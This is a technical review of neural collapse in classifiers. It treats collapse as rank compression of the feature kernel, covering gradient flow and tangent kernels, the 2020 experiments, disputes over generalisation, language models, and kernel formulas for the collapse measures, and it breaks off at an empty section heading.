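# Neural collapse as label-driven rank compression of the feature kernel, and how far dynamical theories explain it

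## Background: features, kernels and gradient flow

Neural collapse is a pattern that appears late in the training of neural networks that classify inputs. Such a network turns each input into a list of numbers, called features, and its final linear layer turns the features into one score per class. If training continues long after the network classifies every training sample correctly, the features of each class converge towards a single point (NC1), the class centres spread into a symmetric arrangement (NC2), the final layer's weights line up with those centres (NC3), and the network comes to pick the class whose centre is nearest to the input's features (NC4).

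Neural collapse can also be described through the kernel, the square matrix of inner products between the features of every pair of training samples. As the features collapse, the kernel loses nearly all of its independent directions, keeping about as many as there are classes. Several theories of why training produces collapse therefore describe how the kernel changes.

### The classifier, its losses and weight decay

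Take N training samples in C classes with n samples in each, so that N = Cn. A deep classifier consists of a feature map, which comprises every layer except the last, and a linear readout. The feature map sends sample i to a vector φᵢ of k numbers. Side by side, these vectors form the k×N feature matrix Φ. The readout is a C×k weight matrix W, and the outputs on the training set are

Ŷ = ΦᵀWᵀ,

an N×C matrix with one row per sample and one column per class. The label matrix Y has the same shape: row i holds a 1 in the column of the sample's class and 0 elsewhere, which is the "one-hot" code. This notation follows Li and Huang (2026), in *Task-Driven Kernel Flows*. Other papers stack the features as rows, or add to the readout a bias, a constant shift for each class score.

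Training lowers a loss, which measures how far Ŷ is from Y. The squared loss is half the sum of the squared entries of Ŷ − Y. The cross-entropy loss exponentiates a sample's scores, rescales them into probabilities, and takes the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. Cross-entropy is more common in practice, and researchers first described collapse in networks trained with it. The squared loss is much easier to analyse, and Seleznova, Weitzner and colleagues (2023), in *Neural (Tangent Kernel) Collapse*, cite experiments in which it performs comparably. Kothapalli and Tirer (2024), in *Can Kernel Methods Explain How the Data Affects Neural Collapse?*, point out that collapse occurs under both losses. However, a proof for one loss does not automatically apply to the other.

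Both losses are still above zero when the network first classifies every training sample correctly. With two classes, for example, scores of (2, 0) classify a sample of the first class correctly but give a cross-entropy of 0.127. Scores of (4, 0) lower it to 0.018, and larger scores always lower it further. Training can therefore keep reducing the loss after the training error reaches zero. Collapse is clearest in this part of training, which is called the terminal phase.

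Weight decay stops the growth. It adds a penalty on squared parameter size, and Li and Huang write the whole objective as

J(W, Φ) = loss(Ŷ, Y) + (λ/2)‖W‖² + (μ/2)‖Φ‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squared entries, λ is the readout penalty and μ the feature penalty. The last term is an idealisation. In an ordinary training run weight decay acts on the weights of the earlier layers, as it does in the two-layer objective that Kothapalli and Tirer use. The μ term replaces that with a direct charge on the features, and whether the replacement is harmless matters a good deal to the proofs that rely on it.

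### What the feature kernel holds

The feature kernel, or Gram matrix, is the N×N matrix K = ΦᵀΦ, whose entry (i, j) is the inner product φᵢ·φⱼ. Its diagonal entries are the squared lengths of the feature vectors, and the squared distance between φᵢ and φⱼ is Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ. K therefore determines the feature vectors up to a rotation or reflection.

The eigenvalues of K measure how strongly the features express different contrasts between samples. Let v be a unit vector of N numbers, one weight per sample. Then vᵀKv is the squared length of the weighted sum Φv, and if v is an eigenvector, this squared length is its eigenvalue. If the eigenvalue is zero, the weighted sum is zero, and no linear readout can detect the contrast given by v. The rank of K is the number of non-zero eigenvalues, which equals the dimension of the space that the training features span. The effective rank and the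 effective dimension are softer counts that allow for eigenvalues that are small but not zero. The k×k matrix ΦΦᵀ has the same non-zero eigenvalues, so one can work with it instead. Lavie, Levi and Kahn (2026) note in *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* that the sample-by-sample and feature-by-feature views are equivalent.

The labels also define a kernel, the label kernel YYᵀ, whose (i, j) entry is 1 if samples i and j share a class and 0 otherwise. It has eigenvalue n with multiplicity C, and its other eigenvalues are zero.

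A linear readout depends on the training features only through K. To see why, hold Φ fixed and train W with penalty λ. Split each row of W into a part inside the span of the training features and a part at right angles to it. The second part multiplies every φᵢ to zero, so it changes no training output and only adds to the penalty. *Flag Varieties*, a 2026 paper on how layers align, gives its fate under the squared loss and continuous-time training: *Flag Varieties* (2026) shows that it shrinks exactly as e^(−λt). What remains has the form W = AᵀΦᵀ for some N×C matrix A. Substituting this gives outputs Ŷ = KA and a penalty ‖W‖² = Tr(AᵀKA), and Φ has dropped out of the problem. Nothing in this substitution depends on the choice of loss, so the conclusion covers cross-entropy as well. For the squared loss the best readout has the closed form

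Ŷ = K(K + λI)⁻¹Y.

Along an eigenvector of K with eigenvalue s, this formula multiplies the labels by s/(s + λ), which is close to 1 when s is much larger than λ and close to 0 when s is much smaller.

Gawade, Fischer and colleagues (2026) prove in *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* that, given the labels, the standard measures of NC1 to NC3 depend only on K, provided NC3 is measured with the penalised readout just described. NC4 concerns new inputs, so it also depends on the inner products between new and old samples.

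### Four samples, two classes

Let samples 1 and 2 belong to class A and samples 3 and 4 to class B, with the features

φ₁ = (2, 0, 1, 0), φ₂ = (2, 0, −1, 0), φ₃ = (0, 2, 0, 1), φ₄ = (0, 2, 0, −1).

The first two coordinates encode the class, and the last two encode differences between samples of the same class. Each sample has squared length 5, two samples of the same class have inner product 3, and samples of different classes have inner product 0. Setting the last two coordinates to zero collapses the features. Every inner product within a class becomes 4, so K equals four times the label kernel.

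| Weights on samples 1 to 4 | Contrast | Eigenvalue before collapse | Eigenvalue after collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | overall mean | 8 | 8 |
| (1, 1, −1, −1) | class A against class B | 8 | 8 |
| (1, −1, 0, 0) | spread inside class A | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 0, 1, −1) | spread inside class B | 2 | 0 |

The rank falls from four to two, the number of classes. With two classes, the symmetric arrangement of the centres is trivial, because subtracting the overall mean leaves them pointing in opposite directions.

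With λ = 2 and the squared loss, the readout multiplies the label columns by 8/(8 + 2), because they lie entirely in the directions with eigenvalue 8. Each sample therefore scores 0.8 for its own class and 0 for the other, both before and after collapse. The spread inside the classes does not improve the fit, but it adds to ‖Φ‖², the sum of the eigenvalues, which is 20 before collapse and 16 after. Collapse therefore lowers a feature penalty of (μ/2)‖Φ‖² by 2μ, with the same loss and the same readout. This is a small example of rank compression, in which the penalty favours removing directions that the labels do not support. The calculation compares only the two end points. It does not show that training moves from one to the other, or that a real network, whose features all depend on shared weights, can make that change.

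How well the readout fits depends on the labels as well as the features. Suppose we keep the original features but relabel the samples so that 1 and 3 form one class and 2 and 4 the other. Half of each label column now lies in a direction with eigenvalue 2, which the readout multiplies by 0.5. Each sample scores 0.65 for its own class and 0.15 for the other. The collapsed features cannot separate the new classes, because samples 1 and 2 have become identical, and every score is 0.4.

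### Gradient flow and the tangent kernel

Write θ for all the parameters of the network together, readout included, and L for the training loss. Gradient descent repeats the step θ → θ − η∇L(θ) with a step size η. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, the differential equation

dθ/dt = −∇L(θ).

The loss never increases under gradient flow, since dL/dt = −‖∇L‖². Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming*, treat gradient flow as an approximation to gradient descent and stochastic gradient descent when the steps are small enough. It leaves out any effects of large steps and batch noise, so theorems about gradient flow may not fully explain experiments.

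Now collect all NC outputs on the training set in one vector f. The chain rule gives the change of the outputs in one line:

df/dt = (∂f/∂θ)(dθ/dt) = −(∂f/∂θ)(∂f/∂θ)ᵀ ∂L/∂f = −Θ ∂L/∂f.

*Neural Tangent Kernel* (Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler, 2018) introduced the tangent kernel Θ = (∂f/∂θ)(∂f/∂θ)ᵀ. Its entries are inner products between parameter gradients, and the entry for samples i and j gives how strongly a small step that changes the output on j also changes the output on i. With several classes, Θ has one N×N block for each pair of outputs. For the squared loss, −∂L/∂f is the remaining error. If Θ stays constant, the error along each of its eigenvectors therefore decays exponentially at a rate equal to the eigenvalue, so it decays fastest along the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.

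The four samples show the effect when we train only the readout, starting from zero and without a penalty. The tangent kernel for each class score is then K. With the original labels, the whole error decays as e^(−8t) and falls to one per cent at t ≈ 0.58. With the swapped labels, the slower part decays as e^(−2t) and takes until t ≈ 2.3 to fall that far. The features stay fixed in this method. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a treatment of deep learning theory, describes training the last layer on random features as ordinary least squares, with no feature learning.

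Once the earlier layers train as well, the two kernels part. Dominé, Anguita and colleagues (2024), in *From Lazy to Rich*, write out the smallest case, a two-layer linear network with outputs W₂W₁X on inputs X. Its tangent kernel is

Θ = I ⊗ K + W₂W₂ᵀ ⊗ XᵀX,

where K = XᵀW₁ᵀW₁X is the feature kernel and ⊗ places a copy of the right-hand matrix, suitably multiplied, in every block of the left-hand one. The first term comes from training the readout. The second comes from training the first layer, and it mixes the readout weights with the similarity of the raw inputs. In deeper networks, as Bordelon and Pehlevan (2022), in *Self-Consistent Dynamical Field Theory of Kernel Evolution in Wide Neural Networks*, show, the tangent kernel is a sum over layers, and each term multiplies the feature kernel of one layer by a kernel of backpropagated gradients. Evidence that Θ has lined up with the labels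 is therefore not yet evidence that K has.

Seleznova and colleagues also use a tangent kernel for the features, which they build from the gradients of φ instead of f. It governs how the features change, and therefore how K changes.

### Kernels that stay fixed and kernels that move

In general Θ changes during training because the gradients depend on θ. But Jacot and colleagues prove that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network grow infinitely wide, with the weights scaled by one over the square root of the width, Θ converges to a kernel that stays fixed throughout training. This kernel depends only on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights, so the labels do not affect it. Researchers call this regime lazy. In the opposite regime, called rich or feature-learning, the internal representation adapts and the kernel moves towards the target.

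Lazy training depends on the scale of the model's output, not on width alone. Chizat and colleagues multiply the output of a model by a large factor α and start it from zero output. The parameters then need to move only a distance of order 1/α to change the outputs by a given amount, and over that distance almost any smooth model is close to linear in its parameters. The usual infinite-width scaling implicitly includes such a factor. In a two-layer network with m hidden units, an output scale of 1/√m leads to lazy training as m grows, but a scale of 1/m does not.

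The same paper tests whether successful networks are lazy. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, a widened VGG-11 network reached 89.7% test accuracy with ordinary training and 61.7% in the linearised regime. A widened ResNet reached 91.0% and 56.7%. Part of the gap is an optimisation failure, since the linearised networks fitted only 61.0% and 55.0% of their training data. The paper attributes this failure to poor conditioning (very unequal eigenvalues). A method with random, unlearned features reached 84.2%. The experiment shows that networks that perform well are far from the lazy limit, but it does not isolate how much of their advantage comes from learned features.

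The lazy and rich regimes are two ends of a continuum. Karkada (2024), in *The lazy (NTK) and rich (μP) regimes*, derives a single "richness" setting for wide networks. At the lazy end, the update to a hidden layer's activation vector stays constant in size as the width grows, while the vector's length grows like the square root of the width, so the relative change vanishes. At the rich end, the update grows at the same rate as the vector. Bordelon and Pehlevan use a comparable parameter, γ₀, which gives the static kernel when set to zero. Dominé and colleagues solve their linear network exactly and find that both the overall scale of the layers at initialisation and their relative scale move the network between the regimes.

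St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi (2025), in *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel*, object to the term "lazy". In a two-layer network of width 10,000, trained on text, no single neuron in the last hidden layer moved by more than about 0.1 on average over the inputs, yet the layer as a whole moved by 4.9, and by 10.6 at width 30,000. They also prove that inner products between last-layer features keep changing in the infinite-width limit. Their objection applies to raw inner products. Theories of wide networks usually divide the kernel by the width, and under Karkada's scaling the divided kernel stays constant. The measurements are inconclusive because the movement grew faster between the two widths than the square root of the width, which suggests that the runs were some way from the limit.

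Collapse requires the feature kernel K to change during training, since K must end up close to a multiple of the label kernel whatever it was at the start. It is an open question what drives this change, and a theory may either derive the cause from the training equations or assume it. Seleznova and colleagues assume that the tangent kernel already has a block for each class and derive collapse from that, under further conditions. Kothapalli and Tirer object that this does not explain why the blocks form. Models that optimise the features directly do not need this assumption, but they leave out the inputs. In October 2026, Gawade and colleagues still described the influence of depth, width and data on collapse as an open question.

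## 2020: Neural collapse is observed

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, made the measurements that these theories try to explain. They studied classifiers trained far into the terminal phase, which was already common practice. They found much the same final-layer geometry across datasets and architectures, even though a network with more parameters than training samples can fit its data in many ways.

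### The experiment

The study covered three families of image classifier (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) and seven datasets: MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10 and ImageNet. To give every class in a dataset the same number of images, Papyan and colleagues cut MNIST to 5,000 images per class, SVHN to 4,600 and ImageNet to 600.

They minimised cross-entropy by stochastic gradient descent with momentum, with a weight decay of 0.0005 (0.0001 on ImageNet). They trained each network for 350 epochs (passes through the data), or 300 on ImageNet, and cut the learning rate tenfold twice during training. They tried 25 learning rates for each pairing of network and dataset, or 10 on ImageNet, and so trained 480 networks in all. For each of the 21 pairings, they kept the network with the best test error in the last epoch.

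They dated the start of the terminal phase to the epoch when training accuracy reached 99.9% (99.6% on ImageNet) rather than 100%, because some images in these datasets are mislabeled. At intervals during training, they passed all the training images through the network and recorded the last-layer features.

### The four regularities

The mean feature vector of class c is μ_c, the mean over all samples is μ_G, and the centred class mean is m_c = μ_c − μ_G. The k×C matrix M has the m_c as its columns. The within-class covariance Σ_W is the average of (φᵢ − μ_c)(φᵢ − μ_c)ᵀ over all samples, where c is the class of sample i. The between-class covariance Σ_B is the average of m_c m_cᵀ over the classes.

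| | Limit as training continues | Quantity plotted |
|---|---|---|
| NC1 | Σ_W → 0 | Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C |
| NC2 | all m_c have equal length, and cos(m_c, m_c′) → −1/(C−1) for every pair | relative spread of the lengths; spread of the cosines; average distance of the cosines from −1/(C−1) |
| NC3 | Wᵀ/‖W‖ − M/‖M‖ → 0 | squared size of this difference |
| NC4 | argmax_c (w_c·φ + b_c) → argmin_c ‖φ − μ_c‖ | share of test images on which the two rules disagree |

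Here w_c is the row of W for class c, b_c is the bias for that class, and † marks the pseudoinverse. The pseudoinverse inverts a matrix along the directions where it is non-zero and gives zero along the others.

With three classes, the end state can be drawn in a plane as three arrows of equal length from the overall mean, 120 degrees apart. The cosine of that angle is −1/2, or −1/(C−1) with C = 3. The tips form an equilateral triangle, which is the simplex equiangular tight frame for three classes. Before collapse, the features of each class form a cloud around one tip, and under NC1 the cloud shrinks onto it. Under NC3, the rows of W, suitably rescaled, lie along the same arrows. Under NC4, the plane divides into three equal sectors, one around each arrow, and the network assigns an input to the class whose sector contains its features. Four classes give a regular tetrahedron, and C classes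 need at least C − 1 dimensions.

An average cosine near −1/(C−1) is not evidence of the frame that NC2 describes. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (Abrahao, 2026) proves that C centred vectors of equal length always have exactly this average cosine, whatever their arrangement. For example, four arrows pointing north, south, east and west are far from a tetrahedron, yet their six pairwise cosines (two of −1 and four of 0) average −1/3. Abrahao withdrew earlier claims of his own for this reason. The 2020 measurements avoid this problem because they track the spread of the cosines and their average absolute distance from −1/(C−1), which is 0.44 for the four arrows.

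All these quantities fell as training went on, and they kept falling well into the terminal phase. The changes are not independent of one another. Papyan and colleagues prove that NC3 and NC4 follow from NC1 and NC2 if the readout is optimal. For fixed features and the squared loss, the best readout without a penalty is

W = (1/C) Mᵀ(Σ_W + Σ_B)†.

Once NC1 is complete, Σ_W is zero, and since Σ_B = MMᵀ/C, the formula reduces to W = M†. NC2 makes the C − 1 non-zero singular values of M equal, so M† is a multiple of Mᵀ, which is NC3. The score of class c then depends on the class only through m_c·(φ − μ_G), and because all the m_c have the same length, the highest score goes to the nearest centre, which is NC4. The paper proves a counterpart for cross-entropy. A theory of collapse therefore has to account mainly for NC1 and NC2.

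The 2020 paper also argues that the simplex frame is a good arrangement of class centres. Suppose C centres can be placed anywhere within distance 1 of the origin, and Gaussian noise of variance σ² blurs them. As σ shrinks, the probability of misclassification falls roughly like e^(−β/σ²), and only the simplex frame and its rotations reach the largest possible β, C/(4(C−1)). This result assumes that the noise vanishes, and it does not explain why gradient descent should find the frame, which the paper leaves to future research.

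### Two ways to measure NC1

Many later papers replace Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C with the simpler ratio Tr Σ_W/Tr Σ_B, but the two can disagree completely. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) use the simpler ratio in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, although they describe their procedure as that of the 2020 paper.

Before collapse, the four samples from the background section have class means (2, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 2, 0, 0), and differ from them only in the last two coordinates. Tr Σ_W is 1 and Tr Σ_B is 2, so the ratio Tr Σ_W / Tr Σ_B is 0.5. The original measure is zero, because Σ_B† is zero in every direction orthogonal to the centred class means, and all the within-class spread lies in such directions. The original measure can therefore be zero while the kernel has rank four, twice the number of classes.

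The two measures can also differ greatly in realistic dimensions. With ten classes, 512 features, NC2 complete and equal within-class spread in every direction, the ratio is 63 times the original measure. The original measure can be the larger one when the network separates some classes only weakly. For example, if three classes have between-class variances of 1 and 0.01 along two axes, and a within-class variance of 0.01 along each, the original measure is 0.34 and the ratio is 0.02. NC1 values from different papers are comparable only if the papers use the same formula.

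Neither formula has a threshold below which collapse counts as complete. Zhao, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizer Choice Matters for the Emergence of Neural Collapse*, note that in real runs the measures usually level off at small non-zero values that depend on the optimiser, among other things.

### Does collapse help on new data?

Papyan and colleagues concluded that the collapsed geometry improves generalisation and robustness. Between the epoch when training error reached zero and the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 pairings of network and dataset, and the median change over all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. It fell in the other three, by 0.63 points for DenseNet on CIFAR-100, 0.96 for ResNet on ImageNet and 2.66 for DenseNet on ImageNet. They chose learning rates by final test error, which biases the comparison in favour of the last epoch.

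To measure robustness, they used DeepFool, which searches for a small change to an image that alters the predicted class. On 100 test images per pairing, the size of this change relative to the size of the image grew by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. A few pairings must account for most of the mean. Both comparisons use two points in the same training run, so they cannot separate the effect of collapse from that of other changes during longer training, including the drops in the learning rate.

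Hui and colleagues objected that the original claim conflated train collapse with test collapse. Train collapse is NC1 on a fixed training set as the number of steps grows. Test collapse, in its weak form, means that the network maps every new input from the same distribution to one of C points. The strong form also requires that point to be the one for the input's most probable class. In practice, the strong form cannot hold at every training set size, because a network trained on ten images would then have to contain the best possible classifier.

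They measured both kinds of collapse on five of the datasets, with ResNet, DenseNet and VGG networks trained for 80,000 steps to a loss near zero. The within-class variance of the training features fell towards zero in most cases, though not for VGG on CIFAR-10 and STL-10. On test data it levelled off far higher in every setting. They also trained ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. More images gave less variance on the test set but more on the training set. They stopped these runs at a finite loss, and expect that the training variance would vanish at every dataset size if training continued forever.

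Galanti, György and Hutter reported in 2021 that collapse carries over to test samples and even to new classes. Hui and colleagues answer that this work does not show collapse at a fixed sample size, which their definition requires. Much of the dispute is therefore about which limit to take. Variance on new data falls as the training set grows, but more training steps on the same data do not remove it. According to *Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks*, inspection of deep networks and of the inferior temporal cortex, a visual area of the brain, does not support neural collapse at all. This is hard to reconcile with the training-set curves, though it fits the results on new data.

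NC4 is the only one of the four properties that the 2020 study measured on test images. A test image can be far from every class centre and still be closest to the centre of the class the network predicts, so NC4 can hold on new data even when NC1 does not.

To test transfer, Hui and colleagues trained networks on two broad classes, odd against even digits in MNIST and animals against objects in CIFAR-10. They then retrained the whole network from various checkpoints to recognise the original classes, using images held out from the first stage. The more collapsed the checkpoint, the lower the final accuracy. As in the 2020 comparisons, the more collapsed checkpoints had also trained for longer, so the lower accuracy may not be due to collapse itself. The result still weakens the general claim that collapse improves the features.

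### Structure inside the collapsed classes

Exact collapse on test images would severely limit such transfer. If a network trained on two groups of five classes mapped every image to one of two points, a classifier using those points could reach at most 20% accuracy on the original ten classes. Real networks don't collapse this completely. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five pairs, such as airplane with dog, and trained ResNet-18 on the five labels until NC1 and NC2 appeared. Each of the five feature clusters still contained two smaller clusters that matched the original classes, even after 1,000 epochs.

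To find out how much information remained, they reduced the features to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method for visualising high-dimensional data, and split each cluster in two without using the original labels. They then trained a linear classifier on the features with the ten reconstructed labels. The classifier reached over 93% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, close to a ResNet-18 trained on the true labels. The procedure used the number of original classes, and the accuracy is for the best matching of clusters to classes.

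The leftover variation corresponds to small eigenvalues of K, which a lightly penalised readout can still use.

Early in training, the features grouped by the ten original classes, and only later by the five labels. When Yang and colleagues instead split each class at random into two, the features again formed ten clusters before they formed twenty. More of the input structure survives when the merged images are less alike. A network trained on the 20 official groups of CIFAR-100 mixed bicycles with motorcycles but kept both apart from buses and trains, which had the same label.

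The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and it varied with the learning rate and weight decay. The paper's theorem shows that a network with one hidden layer keeps two clusters with the same label apart. It covers only a fixed number of gradient steps, so it does not establish whether the separation would last through the terminal phase.

### Unequal classes, many classes and language models

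The 2020 experiments met four conditions listed in *Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024): at most one more class than features, classes of equal size, no near-identical inputs with different labels, and training past zero error. Other researchers have relaxed these conditions separately. When classes differ in size, the arrangement of the class centres depends on label frequency. When images have several labels, the centre for a combination of labels is the average of those labels' centres. With too many classes for a simplex, the centres can still spread evenly over a sphere. *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* (2026) extends neural collapse to regression, where the targets are numbers instead of classes.

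Language models break all four conditions at once. They predict the next token (a word or piece of a word), which makes them classifiers with one class per token. Wu and Papyan trained 230 small transformers, with up to 205 million parameters, on TinyStories, a collection of children's stories written by larger language models. The transformers had 29,233 classes and at most 1,024 features, and were trained for one to ten epochs.

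As the models grew wider and trained for longer, within-class variability fell, the class means spread more evenly over the sphere, and the readout agreed more often with the nearest-class-mean rule. The class means did not develop the equal angles of NC2, and the relative spread of their cosines increased with model size. The readout also did not line up with the class means as NC3 requires.

Validation loss improved along with several of these measures, but larger models also tend to have lower loss. To remove the effect of size, they trained 21 copies of one small model that differed only in the order of the data. Agreement with the nearest-centre rule explained 49% of the variance in validation loss (p = 0.0001), as did evenness on the sphere (p = 0.0002). Within-class variability explained 19% (p = 0.0485), which is weak evidence when seven measures are tested.

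The finding on variability also depends on the formula used to measure it. The usual pairwise measure divides the average variance of two classes by the squared distance between their centres. Wu and Papyan divide by that squared distance a second time, to put more weight on pairs that are hard to tell apart. This makes their measure depend on the scale of the features, so doubling every feature cuts it to a quarter but leaves the usual measure unchanged. Their class means grew longer with width, so part of the fall in variability may reflect scale alone. Abrahao found that the same modification had produced a spurious trend of two orders of magnitude in an earlier version of his work.

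Abrahao used scale-independent measures to examine 14 pretrained models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. He grouped features from the layer before the last by the token that came next. Between 79% and 91% of the variance lay within these groups in 13 of the models, compared with 69% in GPT-2 XL, whose group centres are nearly collinear. The share showed no consistent trend with model size.

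He argues that this spread is necessary, because contexts that end in the same token can still call for different predictions. For a category of two tokens he proves

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I/R²,

where D is the variance of the features within the category, q̄ the average probability of the first token, I the information that the context gives about which of the two comes next, and R a bound on the distance between their readout rows. The proof rests on the linear readout. If the probability is to change with the context, the score difference must change, and with readout rows of limited size it can do so only if the features move. A sharper form of the bound, on the variance of the score difference itself, held for all 286 token pairs he tested, but the median variance was 21 times the minimum. The bound therefore rules out complete collapse without explaining most of the spread.

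A language-like task can come much closer to collapse when the input fully determines the label. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, trained transformers on artificial languages and compared the feature kernel with two ideal kernels, one built from shared meaning and one from the labels alone. In the simplest language, each of 800 inputs named a colour and a shape, and the label was the combination, such as red circle. By epoch 30 the feature kernel reflected shared colours and shapes, and its correlation with the shared-meaning kernel was close to 1 in some models. By epoch 10,000 it had moved towards the label kernel, most clearly in the largest models.

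Real language models followed this path only partway. In the Pythia checkpoints that Abrahao tracked, the share of variance that lies between broad categories of tokens peaked at 15–21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6%. It later rose again by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 in four of six model sizes. OLMo-2, a second model family, met three of the four criteria he had set in advance for the same pattern. The artificial languages favour collapse more than real text does, because their labels have no uncertainty and the models see the same inputs thousands of times. Zhao and colleagues leave open what happens when a model sees each text only once.

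## What collapse does to the kernel's rank and effective dimension

Given the labels, NC1 to NC3 depend only on K. Writing them as conditions on K shows that collapse implies low rank, but the converse is false.

### The kernel of a collapsed network

Suppose NC1 holds exactly, so that every sample of class c has the feature vector μ_c. If sample i belongs to class c and sample j to class c′, then

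Kᵢⱼ = φᵢ·φⱼ = μ_c·μ_c′,

which depends only on the two classes. With the samples sorted by class, K is a C×C grid of blocks, each an n×n square filled with a single repeated number. Collect these numbers in a C×C matrix G. Row i of Y has its one non-zero entry in the column of the sample's class, so multiplying G by Y on the left and Yᵀ on the right copies each entry of G across its block:

K = YGYᵀ.

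The rank of a product cannot exceed the rank of any factor, so K has rank at most C. Conversely, if K has constant class blocks, two samples of the same class are at squared distance Kᵢᵢ + Kⱼⱼ − 2Kᵢⱼ = 0, so their features coincide. Exact NC1 is therefore equivalent to K having constant class blocks.

NC2 concerns the centred class means m_c, so we first subtract the overall mean from every feature. This turns K into the centred kernel HKH, where H = I − J/N and J is a matrix of ones of whatever size fits. The blocks now hold the inner products m_c·m_c′. If the m_c have a common length a and every pairwise cosine is −1/(C−1), the C×C matrix of these inner products is

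(a²C/(C−1)) (I − J/C).

The matrix I − J/C leaves unchanged any vector whose entries sum to zero and sends the constant vector to zero, so it has C−1 eigenvalues of 1 and a single 0. Copying each entry across an n × n block multiplies the nonzero eigenvalues by n, so the centred kernel has C−1 equal eigenvalues of Na²/(C−1), and the rest are zero. In the four-sample example from the background section, a² = 2 after collapse, and the formula gives the eigenvalue of 8 for the contrast between class A and class B.

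Under NC1, equal eigenvalues also imply NC2. A symmetric C×C matrix that maps the constant vector to zero and has C−1 equal eigenvalues must be a multiple of I − J/C, whose entries give the cosines of the simplex frame. Equal eigenvalues are therefore a valid test of the frame, unlike the average cosine.

Neither NC1 nor NC2 fixes the length of the overall mean μ_G. If μ_G is nonzero and orthogonal to the centred class means, K has one more nonzero eigenvalue, N‖μ_G‖², and rank C. If μ_G is zero, K has rank C−1. A collapsed K is a multiple of the label kernel only when this extra eigenvalue equals the other nonzero eigenvalues.

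### NC1, NC2 and NC3 from kernel entries

In practice the blocks are only roughly constant. To measure how far K is from collapse, Gawade and colleagues use two projectors, matrices that keep one part of a vector and remove the rest:

P_B = YYᵀ/n − J/N and P_W = I − YYᵀ/n.

For a vector with one number per sample, multiplying by YYᵀ/n replaces each number with its class average, and multiplying by J/N replaces it with the overall average. So P_B gives the class average minus the overall average, and P_W gives each sample's deviation from its class average. P_B has rank C−1 and P_W has rank N−C, which leaves one direction for the overall average.

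Applied to the features, P_B gives the centred class mean of each sample, and P_W gives the difference between the sample and its class mean. The squared sizes of these two sets of vectors are Tr(P_B K) = N Tr Σ_B and Tr(P_W K) = N Tr Σ_W. Therefore

NC1 = Tr Σ_W / Tr Σ_B = Tr(P_W K)/Tr(P_B K).

Kothapalli and Tirer had already written the same ratio using averages of kernel entries. When classes are the same size, Tr Σ_W is the average diagonal entry minus the average entry in the same-class blocks, and Tr Σ_B is the average entry in the same-class blocks minus the average of all entries. For the four samples before collapse, these three averages are 5, 4 and 2, so the ratio is (5 − 4)/(4 − 2) = 0.5, as before.

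The original 2020 measure, Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†)/C, also has a kernel form:

(1/C) ‖(P_B K P_B)† K P_W‖².

It involves only the part of K that links the within-class directions to the between-class ones, which is zero for the four samples.

To compute NC2, Gawade and colleagues average K over pairs of classes and centre the result, which gives the inner products m_c·m_c′ of the centred class means. They divide these by the lengths of the means to get cosines, and NC2 is the square root of the summed squared differences between these cosines and those of a simplex. For four class means pointing north, south, east and west, it is about 1.63. NC2 ignores lengths, but when it is zero the lengths must be equal, because centred class means add up to zero and vectors at simplex angles can do so only if they have the same length.

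For NC3, they replace the trained classifier with the ridge readout, the penalised squared-loss readout from the background section, with penalty κ:

W = Yᵀ(K + κI)⁻¹Φᵀ.

The rows of this matrix and the class means are both weighted sums of the training features, so their inner products can all be computed from K. NC3 is 1 minus the average cosine between the centred rows and the centred class means. This value can differ from the NC3 of the classifier that the network learned.

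These formulas hold for any features. They become very simple when K has only three distinct entries, one on the diagonal, one for pairs in the same class and one for pairs in different classes. Such a kernel has one eigenvalue λ_B on the C−1 between-class directions and one eigenvalue λ_W on the N−C within-class directions. Then NC2 and NC3 are exactly zero, whatever the value of λ_W, and

NC1 = (N−C)λ_W / ((C−1)λ_B).

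Gawade and colleagues use this case to derive a law for how NC1 falls from layer to layer. The case also shows that a network can satisfy NC2 and NC3 perfectly while the features within each class are still spread out.

### Low rank without collapse

A kernel can have rank C even when NC1 fails. Let e_c be the unit vector along axis c, and give each sample i of class c the feature vector φᵢ = aᵢe_c, where the length aᵢ > 0 can vary between samples. The features span C dimensions, so K has rank C, but NC1 holds only if the feature vectors within each class have the same length.

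Suppose the features of ten classes lie along ten orthogonal axes, one per class, and half the samples in each class have length 1 and the other half length 3. K then has ten eigenvalues of 5n and no other nonzero eigenvalues. A collapsed network whose features all have length √5 along the same axes has the same eigenvalues, but its NC1 is 0, compared with 0.28 for the first network. The eigenvalues of K alone cannot establish NC1, because collapse also depends on how the eigenvectors line up with the classes. Centring helps a little in this case, since the first network's centred kernel has nine eigenvalues of 5n and a tenth of n, which a collapsed network would not have.

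A linear readout with each row of W along one axis classifies the rays perfectly. Under cross-entropy, a longer feature vector on the right ray gives a more confident correct answer. *Neural Collapse by Design* (Koromilas, Gianakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) argues that this freedom of length is one reason networks trained with cross-entropy stop short of collapse. If weight decay acts only on the classifier, training can lower the penalty without changing any score by shrinking the classifier and lengthening the features. The squared loss penalizes unequal lengths on a ray, because they give unequal scores for the same target.

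Bounding the rank of K is therefore weaker than deriving collapse. For example, Li and Huang prove that K has rank at most C at any stable steady state of their model, and the rays satisfy that bound.

### Counting directions

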